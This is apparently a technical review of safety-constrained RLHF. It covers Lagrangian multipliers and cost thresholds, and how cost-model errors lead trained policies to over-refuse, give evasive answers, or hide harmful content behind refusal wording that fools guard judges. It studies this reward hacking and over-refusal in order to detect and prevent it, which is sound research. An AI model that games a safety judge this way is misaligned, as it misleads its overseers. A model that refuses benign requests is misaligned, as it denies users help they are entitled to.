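A batch of 100 harmless answers with a threshold of 0 shows how false alarms affect training through the shared multiplier. The cost model correctly scores 60 of the answers at −1 and wrongly scores the other 40 at +2. The average cost is +0.2, which violates the constraint even though every answer is harmless. The policy can meet the constraint again by replacing four of the wrongly scored answers with refusals that score −3, since each replacement lowers the total cost by 5. If it replaced correctly scored answers instead, it would need ten refusals, since each would lower the total by only 2.

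The multiplier keeps rising until the policy changes. In its first round, Safe RLHF started with a multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.01. If the average stayed at +0.2, the multiplier would reach about 1.25 after 100 updates. On an unrelated prompt, a modestly useful answer might have a reward of 1.2 and a correct cost of −1, while the refusal again has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. Refusing lowers the reward by 2.2 and the cost by 2, so it scores higher than answering once the multiplier exceeds 1.1. Training would then start to steer the policy away from this answer because of false alarms on other prompts.

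The reverse error is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. In a second batch, 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten dangerous ones have a correct cost of +5. The average is −0.4, so the constraint accepts this batch after rejecting the harmless one, and the multiplier falls.

A stricter threshold, such as the −3 used in Safe RLHF's later rounds, would reject the second batch but make the first much harder to fix. A score of −3 corresponds to a 95% chance that annotators would call a response safe. In the first batch, only a policy that refused all 100 prompts would reach an average of −3. With a real cost model, good answers may score well below −3, which would make the threshold easy to meet. Developers can check this with the good answers they score before training. If the average cost of those answers is above the threshold, the policy cannot meet it on such prompts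 by giving good answers.

### Fixed weights and an adaptive multiplier

Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier in Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did. The adaptive multiplier fell once the average cost met the threshold, which reduced the pressure to make safe answers safer.

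In theory, a fixed weight can do as well as an adaptive multiplier. If training could reach any policy, and at least one policy had an average cost strictly below the threshold, then the best policy under the constraint would also be the best policy for some fixed weight. The adaptive multiplier would only save developers the search for that weight. Its advantage in these runs must therefore come from the details of the comparison or of the training. The best fixed weight may lie between 1 and 2, where the team tested no values. A weight that changes during training may also lead to a policy that no constant weight reaches in the same number of steps. The formula for the fixed-weight runs also does not divide by $1+\lambda$. If the team trained with it as written, a weight of 100 made the KL penalty negligible and probably damaged the text.

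The comparison also provides little evidence about false refusals. Dai and colleagues built their evaluation set from prompts for the 14 harm categories, open-source datasets and attacks on their own models. A policy that refused many benign questions could still do well on it.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a way to find the weight that takes less computation. Since a higher weight never raises the ideal policy's average cost, a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest weight that meets the limit. In a test that selected among responses sampled from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the search gave a weight of about 0.6. Lower weights broke the limit. Higher weights met it but lost reward, and a weight of 2.0 made responses only slightly more harmless.

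The paper also suggests repeating the search on resampled prompts and using one of the higher estimates of the weight, to be conservative. This protects against sampling error, which a theorem in the paper bounds. But neither the resampling nor the theorem accounts for errors in the two scorers. When the cost model has many false alarms, a higher weight leads to more refusals of good questions.

### A fixed penalty that switches off

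In Certifiable Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues drop the adaptive multiplier and use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit. With $\tau$ for the limit, the policy maximises

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\max\{\mathbb{E}[C]-\tau,\;0\}$$

Their theorem assumes that every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and that $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The policy that maximises this objective then has at least as much average reward as the best policy within the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

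The best compliant policy incurs no penalty, so the maximising policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the compliant policy's reward. This proves the first claim. For the second, suppose that the maximising policy exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Its penalty would be more than $R_{\max}$, so its total would be negative. The proof assumes that the compliant policy's total is at least zero, which contradicts the maximising policy having the highest total.

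That last step needs the compliant policy's average reward to be non-negative, a condition the theorem does not state. Safe RLHF's rewards can be negative, and refusals are likely to have low ones. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the theorem requires a weight of 50. Refusing everything has a reward of −5 and exactly meets the limit, while answering everything has a reward of 5 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. The penalty of 7.5 reduces the score for answering everything to −2.5, which is still higher than −5, so the penalized objective favors a policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Doubling the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ fixes the proof.

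Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment rather than using $R_{\max}$. If rewards went up to 5, a weight of 30 would guarantee an excess of at most 0.17, or 0.33 when rewards can be negative. This guarantee is loose because their cost scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing safe from unsafe. It also covers only the learned score, so the cost model's average error must be added to the bound.

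The penalty applies to the average cost, so it also affects answers that are already safe. Whenever the average is too high, every response in the batch gets the same linear penalty on its cost as in Safe RLHF, with a weight of $\lambda$. Suppose again that refusing loses 5 points of reward. At a weight of 30, training favors the refusal if it lowers the cost by more than one sixth of a point. An answer with a cost of 0.3 is safe on this scale, but a refusal with a cost of 0.05 lowers the cost by 0.25 and the penalty by 7.5, which is more than the 5 points of reward it loses.

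Pandit and colleagues' test fits this calculation. They compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. With the varying weight, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, stayed above 0.5. At 30, every response to ordinary and jailbreak prompts fell below 0.5, but many had low rewards, and Pandit and colleagues describe a significant drop in helpfulness. The two weights differed both in size and in whether they varied, so the test doesn't separate those effects. The weights of 5 or 10 in Safe RLHF don't help in choosing this weight, because its costs have no fixed range.

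The theorem's first claim implies that an ideally trained policy would lose no more reward than the limit requires, so the loss at 30 suggests that training overshot. A batch only slightly over the limit triggers the penalty's full push, and the policy may lose useful answers before the penalty switches off. Later updates must then relearn those answers from the reward.

When Pandit and colleagues swapped the cost models, they also varied the penalty method. Their results show how much the penalty depends on the cost model.

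| Share of responses judged safe (safe and helpful), Pandit and colleagues | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 64.0% (59.2%) | 70.3% (63.0%) |
| Rival classifier | 75.3% (65.6%) | 93.6% (90.3%) |

The fixed penalty added 6.3 points of safety with Safe RLHF's cost model and 18.3 points with the rival classifier. This is consistent with a stronger penalty helping more when the scores are better. But the two cost models also use different scales, so a weight that suits one may be too large or too small for the other. The choice of prompts also favors the classifier, as in Pandit and colleagues' other tests.

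### More confidence and control of the tail

The release test of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applies the limit to an upper confidence bound, so the policy must leave a safety margin. If 1,000 held-out prompts have the same proportions as the batch of 60 correct and 40 wrong scores, the margin is about 0.08 for a 95% bound from the usual normal approximation. The policy then needs six refusals per 100 prompts instead of four. The test gives more certainty about the learned score, and when that score is wrong, the extra certainty requires extra refusals. The batch with ten dangerous answers would still pass, because its average is far enough below zero.

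Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues published a method in 2026 that addresses those dangerous answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* explains that the method replaces the limit on the average cost with a dominance constraint on the whole distribution of costs. In its standard form, such a constraint requires that the policy exceed each cost level no more often than a reference distribution does. If 5% of the reference's costs were above 4, a policy that gave 10% of its responses a cost of 5 would fail, however safe the rest were.

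This removes offsetting but makes the method depend on the highest scores. Once a policy is fairly safe, false alarms can make up most of the high scores, as the base rates in the previous section imply. The constraint would then mainly limit harmless answers. It would also allow any dangerous answer with a low score.

Du and colleagues point out that the theoretical bound of Huang and colleagues (2024) assumes that the best policy under the cost model in use also satisfies the real constraint. They call this assumption hard to verify, and it could be false if the cost model misses a common harm. Du and colleagues also note that the bound of Wachi and colleagues (2024) includes the gap between the multiplier in use and the optimal one, and that nothing limits this gap. A developer who sets the multiplier with faulty cost scores cannot know how large the gap is.

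### A limit for each example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, come closer to Safe RLHF's original limit on every response by giving each training example its own limit and its own multiplier. They do not use a learned cost model in training. Their data consist of prompts labelled safe or unsafe, along with stock refusals, and they impose two kinds of limit:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\,|\,x)\ge\varepsilon_U\;\text{ for each unsafe prompt},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\,|\,x)\le\varepsilon_H\;\text{ for each safe prompt}$$

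Within these limits, the policy stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe version of LLaMA-7B. Each example has its own multiplier, which grows while that example breaks its limit, so an easy example cannot offset a hard one. The method also adds a squared penalty for violations to make training more stable.

Hounie and colleagues compared this with limits on the average. GPT-5.1 judged the trained models' answers to ordinary instructions against the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. Other columns show how often each model refused harmful prompts from BeaverTails and how often Safe RLHF's unified cost model rated responses to a second set of prompts as harmless.

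| Result, % (Hounie and colleagues) | Win rate on ordinary instructions | Harmful prompts refused | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
| Average limit, loosest | 49.6 | 39.7 | 56.8 |
| Average limit, middle | 44.2 | 70.0 | 88.0 |
| Average limit, strictest | 41.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Limit for each example | 45.0 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Limit for each example, slightly relaxed | 46.8 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
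| Limit for each example, most relaxed | 49.9 | 21.0 | 45.8 |

Per-example limits gave a win rate 3.8 points higher than the strictest average limit did, at almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the mean violation was 0.09 with per-example limits, 0.31 with average limits and 0.32 with a fixed penalty.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In a second table in the paper, which gives a spread for each result, the share rated harmless is 96% ± 2 with limits for each example and 78% ± 30 with the strictest average limit. The two tables also give different KL divergences for how far the average-limit model moved from the starting model, 5 in one and 0.17 in the other. Hounie and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to the larger divergence.

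A limit for each training example does not guarantee anything about new prompts. When Hounie and colleagues trained on a smaller Safe RLHF dataset, the limits changed the model's behaviour on training examples but barely changed it on test examples. They then switched to BeaverTails, took prompts from its three most common harm categories, and kept only those on which more than two annotators agreed unanimously.

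That filter matters because these per-example limits make each wrong label more harmful. If someone labels a benign prompt unsafe, its multiplier keeps growing until the policy refuses. With an average limit, the policy could still exceed the limit on that one prompt. The relaxed version reduces the problem by letting an example exceed its limit with a penalty, which stops the multiplier from growing indefinitely.

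Using a faulty cost model to set the limits would be worse. In the batch with 40 false alarms, the average constraint required four refusals and the confidence bound required six. A limit of zero on every response would require the policy to replace all 40 answers. In the other batch, the same limit would catch all ten dangerous answers. Stricter enforcement increases the effect of both correct and incorrect scores.

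### Limiting refusals directly

The limit on refusing safe prompts is the only one of these constraints that opposes false alarms. Suppose developers add it to Safe RLHF, with its own multiplier $\mu$ for refusing a prompt that people have labelled safe. On such a prompt, the refusal wins only if

$$\lambda\,\big[C(a)-C(r)\big]\;>\;R(a)-R(r)+\mu$$

In the first example, the cost model wrongly scored the answer +1. With a cost multiplier of 2, refusing gains 8 points but loses 5 points of reward, a net gain of 3, so any $\mu$ above 3 would keep the answer.

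The two constraints can also conflict, which would warn developers that the cost model or the threshold is wrong. Suppose the policy may refuse at most two of the 40 benign prompts with false alarms, and its only options are the original answers and refusals. Two refusals bring the average cost down to +0.1, which is still too high. Refusing five of the other 60 prompts would bring the cost within its limit, but if people have labelled those safe as well, no policy satisfies both limits. Both multipliers would then keep rising, whereas with the cost constraint alone, training would settle on a few unnecessary refusals and appear to have succeeded.

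Hounie and colleagues don't show how much this limit helps by itself, since their runs with average limits include it too. They also didn't test the models on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, where false refusals are most likely. A fall in the win rate on ordinary instructions could come from refusals or from worse answers.

Their limit also applies only to the stock refusal. On safe prompts, it caps that refusal's average log-probability per token at −2, so a ten-token stock refusal can have a probability of at most about two in a billion. The limit does not cover refusals worded differently or vague replies that never refuse. If the cost model gives such a reply a low score, the policy can satisfy both constraints without answering the question.

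## Detecting evasive answers that satisfy the cost model

A policy can get a low cost without being both safe and useful by refusing, by giving a vague or deflecting answer, or by using the wording of a refusal while supplying the harmful content anyway. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a refusal or a remark that chemicals require care withholds information the user needs to stay safe. If a user asks how to forge a prescription, the model might say that it cannot help with fraud and then explain how to do it. A cost model that associates refusals with safety may give this harmful reply a low cost. All three behaviors can lower the average cost, so developers need other measurements to tell them apart.

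### Raters who rewarded evasion

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early evasive assistant that Anthropic trained before Safe RLHF existed. The model could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and giving a reply such as "I can't answer that". The data collection made this worse. To explore the model's weaknesses, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two at each turn. The resulting data contained examples of what to avoid, but not of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly compensated by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

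*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable question, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They blamed the crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasion. Their new method replaced human harm labels with the judgements of a language model that applied 16 written principles. They also told the people comparing the finished models to prefer the reply that explained its objection when two replies were equally harmless. They found the new assistant "virtually never evasive". Under the new instruction, the older kind of model's harmlessness scores fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The instruction favored the new model's style, so part of the new model's advantage may come from the scoring.

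With too much training, the new model developed another stock reply, adding reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts, for example by telling users that they were valued. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. They also got much better results when the labelling model gave probabilities instead of labels of 0 or 1.

Developers have since discouraged unhelpful answers more strongly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a safe but empty reply gets a low score. In its current constitution for Claude, a document about how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

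The old behaviour can still return when training rewards only safety. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), a defence policy trained only on adversarial prompts learned to put refusals in front of answers to benign prompts as well. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct normally solved a school maths problem about children following an ice cream truck, but declined to solve it when such a refusal was in place. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes overly cautious replies among its examples of reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists over-refusal and a collapse into templates among the main ways models exploit a reward for answering safety questions about images.

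### How labels favor refusals and vague answers

Safe RLHF's labels count a refusal as safe, so a policy gains by refusing whenever the reduction in cost, weighted by the multiplier, exceeds the lost reward. The labelling guide gives vague answers a similar advantage. Ji and colleagues give the example question of whether it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt. They label a mistaken yes unsafe and add that a model should either not say it or not say it wrong, so a model that lacks the facts can get a safe label by not answering. On political questions, they treat strong opinions as unsafe and a neutral account of both sides as safe, so a policy can appear neutral by never committing to anything. Annotators count ambiguous wording against a reply only when they rank two replies of similar safety, and it does not change the safe or unsafe label.

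The guide covers replies that combine cautious wording with bad advice. In one example, which Ji and colleagues mark as unsafe, the reply says that drink-driving is illegal but asks the user to drive slowly when doing it. But a cost model can learn to treat such replies as unsafe only if its training data contain enough of them.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for evasive answers in two datasets used to train guard classifiers. They counted responses to harmful prompts by whether the response refused and whether it was labelled harmful.

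| Responses to harmful prompts (Feng and colleagues) | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Answer, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Answer, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled harmless. Labeling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. The labels may all be correct, but the data contain almost no examples of harmful refusals. Developers often collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. Feng and colleagues found that many guard classifiers partly treat refusal language as evidence that a response is harmless.

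The classifiers trained on a third dataset, Aegis2, relied much less on the link between refusals and safe labels. Its makers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, some of which explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation. Feng and colleagues did not audit Safe RLHF's data, where the policy being trained writes both the safe and the unsafe responses. The link may be weaker there, and anyone with the data can check by making the same four counts.

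### Training against a judge's harm probability

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tracked a judge's errors through training. Jev is a commercial judge that takes a fixed yes-or-no question about a response and returns a probability instead of text. They used it to train two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Their method rewards responses judged less harmful without using a Lagrangian constraint, so it has no cost limit or multiplier. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the probability that the response is harmful. On benign and general prompts, it is 1 minus the probability that the response refuses. Under Jev's refusal question, deflecting, lecturing and answering only a sanitised version of the request also count as refusing. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the average of the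 eight more likely. About 40% of the prompts are harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions.

The study compared this probability reward with five variants:

- A yes-or-no reward pays 1 if Jev's harm probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- A delegated reward sends the responses that Jev is unsure about to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a yes-or-no verdict.
- A verdict reward has gpt-4o-mini judge every response to a harmful prompt.
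- A helpfulness variant keeps the probability reward and adds a helpfulness score on benign and general prompts.
- A WildGuard variant replaces Jev with WildGuard, an open guard classifier, for both harm and refusal.

Lee and colleagues ran each variant twice with different random seeds. They tested the yes-or-no and WildGuard rewards only on Llama.

Before training, they checked Jev on 1,609 responses with human labels. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. These errors were missed harms, whereas Pandit and colleagues found false alarms in Safe RLHF's cost model. Other classifiers made similar errors. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 responses, when about three would be expected by chance.

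### The share and the amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues call a harmful response a confident miss if the judge is at least 93% sure that it is harmless. They chose this cut-off from 100 labelled examples, as the lowest level at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts were right. For WildGuard, the same rule gave 99%. They then measured two quantities:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all harmful responses}},\qquad \text{amount}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses to harmful prompts}}$$

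Suppose that early in training, a policy writes 1,000 responses to harmful prompts. The judge confidently passes 10 of the 100 that are harmful. The share is then 10% of harmful responses, and the amount is 1% of all responses. Later, only 20 in 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge confidently passes 5 of them. The share has risen to 25%, but the amount has fallen to 0.5%. The share rose because training halved the harmful responses that the judge confidently passes but cut the rest by more, from 90 to 15. A rise in the amount would be worse, because the policy would be writing more of the harm that the judge misses.

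Lee and colleagues counted harmful responses using two reference judges that did not affect the reward, the guard classifier Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-120b. They compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

In the main Llama run with the probability reward, Qwen3Guard marked 10.3% of responses to harmful prompts as harmful at first and 3.0% later. Jev passed 14.3% of those marked responses at first and 18.1% later. As a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts, the responses that Qwen3Guard marked harmful and Jev passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. In the second run, the share of marked responses that Jev passed rose from 12.5% to 32.1%, while the percentage of all responses fell from 1.74% to 1.30%. The percentage of all responses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness score, and the fall was statistically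 significant in seven.

The next table gives the Llama results, with a slash separating the two runs. Passed harm is as measured by Qwen3Guard. Lee and colleagues used 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the HarmBench column gives the percentage that drew a harmful answer. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last column shows how often gpt-oss judged the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions better than the starting model's.

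| Reward on Llama, % (Lee and colleagues) | Passed harm, early → late | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Probability | 1.48→0.54 / 1.74→1.30 | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Yes or no | 2.41→3.93 / 2.00→3.74 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Delegated | 1.58→2.59 / 1.65→2.27 | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
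| gpt-4o-mini verdict | 1.67→2.71 / 2.17→2.60 | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 25.3 / 33.1 |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.25→0.47 / 1.43→0.47 | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| WildGuard | 0.27→0.21 / 0.16→0.21 | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |

### Rewards that increased missed harm

Under the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Jev was still the judge, so the difference came from the form of the reward. Both runs also produced fewer harmful answers on HarmBench than the starting model, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have approved them.

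A yes-or-no reward is the same for a harm probability of 0.49 as for 0.01. It also gives the policy little to learn from, because in 92% of the groups of eight responses to a harmful prompt, every response got the same reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. When rewards did differ within a group early in training, their standard deviation was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 under the probability reward. Rare, large corrections could explain the rise in passed harm, but Lee and colleagues did not isolate the cause. When measured with Qwen3Guard, the rise was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, which make up a tenth of the harmful prompts. When measured with the other reference judge, gpt-oss, there was no significant change on those prompts.

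The WildGuard runs produced responses that combine refusal wording with harmful content. Passed harm stayed flat by Qwen3Guard's count, but by gpt-oss's count it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, where the change was not significant. Most of the responses behind the larger rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. The run with the larger rise had 310 such late responses, and Qwen3Guard marked only 18 of them as unsafe.

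Total harm in that run still fell. Dividing the amount by the share gives the proportion of responses that gpt-oss labelled harmful, which dropped from about 10% to 3%. But WildGuard passed 66% of the remaining harmful responses with high confidence, up from 10%. The benchmark results also moved in opposite directions. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0%, while the score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, rose from 0.018 to 0.046.

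WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, the dataset in which no refusal is labelled harmful. This is consistent with the behaviour of the policy trained against WildGuard. The link remains a hypothesis because Lee and colleagues did not retrain WildGuard on other data, and their human audit did not cover these runs.

Passing uncertain cases to a second judge, gpt-4o-mini, did not solve the problem. Under the delegated reward, Jev's confident misses never reach gpt-4o-mini, which agreed with 97–98% of Jev's confident verdicts anyway. On Llama, delegation raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard in both runs without a clear gain in safety.

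### Thin answers and refusals

The probability reward made Llama's answers less useful without making it refuse more. In the two trained models, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 28.7% to 25.6% and 15.7%, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who tracked only refusals. But the models won only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons with the starting model, and their answers to ordinary instructions averaged 183 and 283 tokens, down from 444. Short answers are not necessarily evasive, but the reward on benign prompts depended only on whether the model refused, so a thin answer could get the same reward as a full one.

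The helpfulness variant changes the reward on benign and general prompts to

$$r=\frac{h}{4}-p_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $h$ is Jev's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. A vague reply with a rating of 1 and a refusal probability of 0.1 earned 0.9 under the original reward but earns only 0.15 here. An excellent answer that clearly does not refuse earns 1 under both. With this term, Llama's win rate rose to 59.4% and 53.2%, although its answers were still shorter than the starting model's. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 1.7% and 3.3%.

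The helpfulness term did not solve over-refusal. In both pairs of runs, Llama refused more OR-Bench-Hard prompts with the term than without it. On Qwen, the probability reward raised refusals from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9% in two runs without the term, compared with 70.2% and 26.6% in the runs with it. The term raised Qwen's win rate from 16.8% and 19.7% to 44.1% and 46.5%, still below that of the starting model. It therefore helped with ordinary instructions, but the two Qwen runs differ too much to show its effect on borderline ones.

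### What people thought of the missed harm

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two other Llama runs, which used the probability reward with a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only 13.3% of these. The table counts only responses that Qwen3Guard marked as unsafe, and of the 18 such responses among the 60, the final human label was harmful for 11.1%. Qwen3Guard therefore overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

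The two annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They never agreed that a confident miss was harmful. If one annotator's vote had been enough, 33.3% of the 60 responses would have counted as harmful. Many of these cases seem to be ones where people have no settled view of what counts as harm.

Using stronger judges did not solve the problem either. Across the whole sample, Jev confidently passed 10 responses whose final label was harmful. gpt-4o-mini flagged none of them, and the frontier models gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 flagged only one, the same one in both cases.

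The audit suggests that the rate of passed harm was much lower than Qwen3Guard's figures, but it cannot confirm that the rate fell. If one in nine of Qwen3Guard's positives were really harmful throughout the main run, the rate fell from about 0.16% to 0.06%, rather than from 1.48% to 0.54%. Nobody labelled responses from early in training, so that proportion may have changed during the run.

The results may also not carry over to Safe RLHF, where a harmful response with a low cost helps lower the multiplier that all prompts share. Lee and colleagues' reward has no such feedback. However, Safe RLHF's cost does vary continuously, like the probability reward.

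### What to log during training

At regular intervals, developers can sample responses to a fixed set of ordinary, pseudo-harmful and harmful prompts. A single refusal rate is not enough, because it depends on what counts as refusing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) separates much of the deflection from plain refusal by using a grader that classifies responses as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without answering. But the grader counts any direct attempt as an answer, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so a vague reply can pass as one. Developers therefore also need to score the helpfulness of responses that do not refuse.

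Searching for stock phrases at the start of a response misses other forms of refusal. The taxonomy in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit refusals from those that a reader must infer, and it includes hedges, changes of topic and explanations that delay the refusal. A phrase search would also count a reply as an ordinary refusal even if it goes on to comply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that an image cannot answer, avoids this by giving each response a main label and a separate mark if it contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. Marking responses to harmful prompts in the same way would identify those that Qwen3Guard mostly missed.

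The log should therefore record each response's cost, reward, refusal class, mixed-response mark and helpfulness score, along with harm verdicts from two judges not used in training. Different combinations of these values suggest different behaviours.

| Pattern while the average cost falls | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|
| Refusals of benign prompts rise, and the remaining answers stay as helpful as before | Plain refusal |
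| Direct refusals stay level, but helpfulness falls, indirect refusals rise, or answers become shorter or repeat stock sentences | Vague or deflecting answers |
| More responses to harmful prompts have the mixed mark, and an outside judge finds more harm among low-cost responses | Refusal wording with harmful content |

The log should include both the share of harm that the cost model passes and the amount, since a rising share alone may only mean that training is removing the harm the cost model detects. With Safe RLHF's scores, a cost below about −2.6 corresponds to 93% confidence that a response is safe, if the scores are well calibrated. If the two outside judges disagree about the trend, as they did in the WildGuard runs, people should read the responses that the judges rated differently.

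Developers should also test the model at several points in training. In one Llama run that used gpt-4o-mini's verdict as the reward, the model gave harmful answers to 73% of the HarmBench requests at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. At least two people should label each sampled response from early and late in the run, using the same rules throughout and recording every disagreement.

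## Finding harms that the cost model misses

Some harms are missing from the labels that a cost model learns from. The labelling scheme may have no category for them, or the model that wrote the example responses may never have produced them. Others arise only in a wider context than a single question and answer. The cost model can also miss a harm that the labels cover well, once training has moved the policy toward responses that no annotator saw.

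### Gaps in the categories and examples

Dai and colleagues used a single set of 14 harm categories and took all their first-round responses from one small model, Alpaca-7B. They sampled it at four temperatures, which control how random the text is, but changing the temperature only varies the wording and adds no knowledge. If the model cannot write a competent plan for falsifying a company's accounts, annotators never label one, and the cost model has to score such plans by their resemblance to clumsier ones.

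*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests guard classifiers on harms concealed by technical terms. Its test set, ExpGuardTest, has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. In one example, a user asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk, so hiding it would mislead anyone who relied on the valuation.

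The table shows how well several guards judged responses. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful responses that the guard flags. BeaverDam comes from the BeaverTails team.

| F1 on responses, % | BeaverTails | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | ExpGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.1 | 86.3 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
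| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0 | 84.5 | 70.5 | 84.2 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 74.9 | 62.5 | 50.3 | 87.2 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 73.9 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| ExpGuard | 81.8 | 85.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 |

F1 depends partly on how many responses in a test are harmful, so comparing guards within a column is safer than comparing one guard's scores across columns. BeaverDam scores 6 points higher than WildGuard on BeaverTails and 28 points lower on HarmBench. Safe RLHF's cost model was not in the comparison, but it learned from BeaverTails' categories, so it probably has gaps similar to BeaverDam's.

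ExpGuard leads on ExpGuardTest partly because its training data came from the same process as the test. That process also shows how new categories can create false alarms. Three language models assigned the labels, and two matching votes were enough. Two of the three classed a question about how to perform Durkan's test, a simple wrist examination for carpal tunnel syndrome, as "unqualified professional advice", though many nurses and patients would call it an ordinary question.

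*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that guards with strong results on well-known datasets failed on a finer scheme of 23 categories, although the paper also promotes a rival guard from the games company Roblox. Some newer guards take the list of categories as input each time they run. *RSafe* (2025) describes one that reasons over whatever categories the user supplies. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained another, *ProGuard*, with categories randomly deleted from the list. When the right category was missing, the guard had to recognise that the harm lay outside the list and suggest a name for it. They report a 52.6% improvement in detecting such harms, but the examples came from existing safety datasets, so people had already recognised them all as unsafe.

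Repairing a known gap may take few examples. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes Latent Guard, which detects harm from a language model's internal activations and did poorly on categories missing from its examples. The paper proposes adding about 50 examples of the missing category. Discovering that a category is missing is harder.

### Harm that depends on later steps

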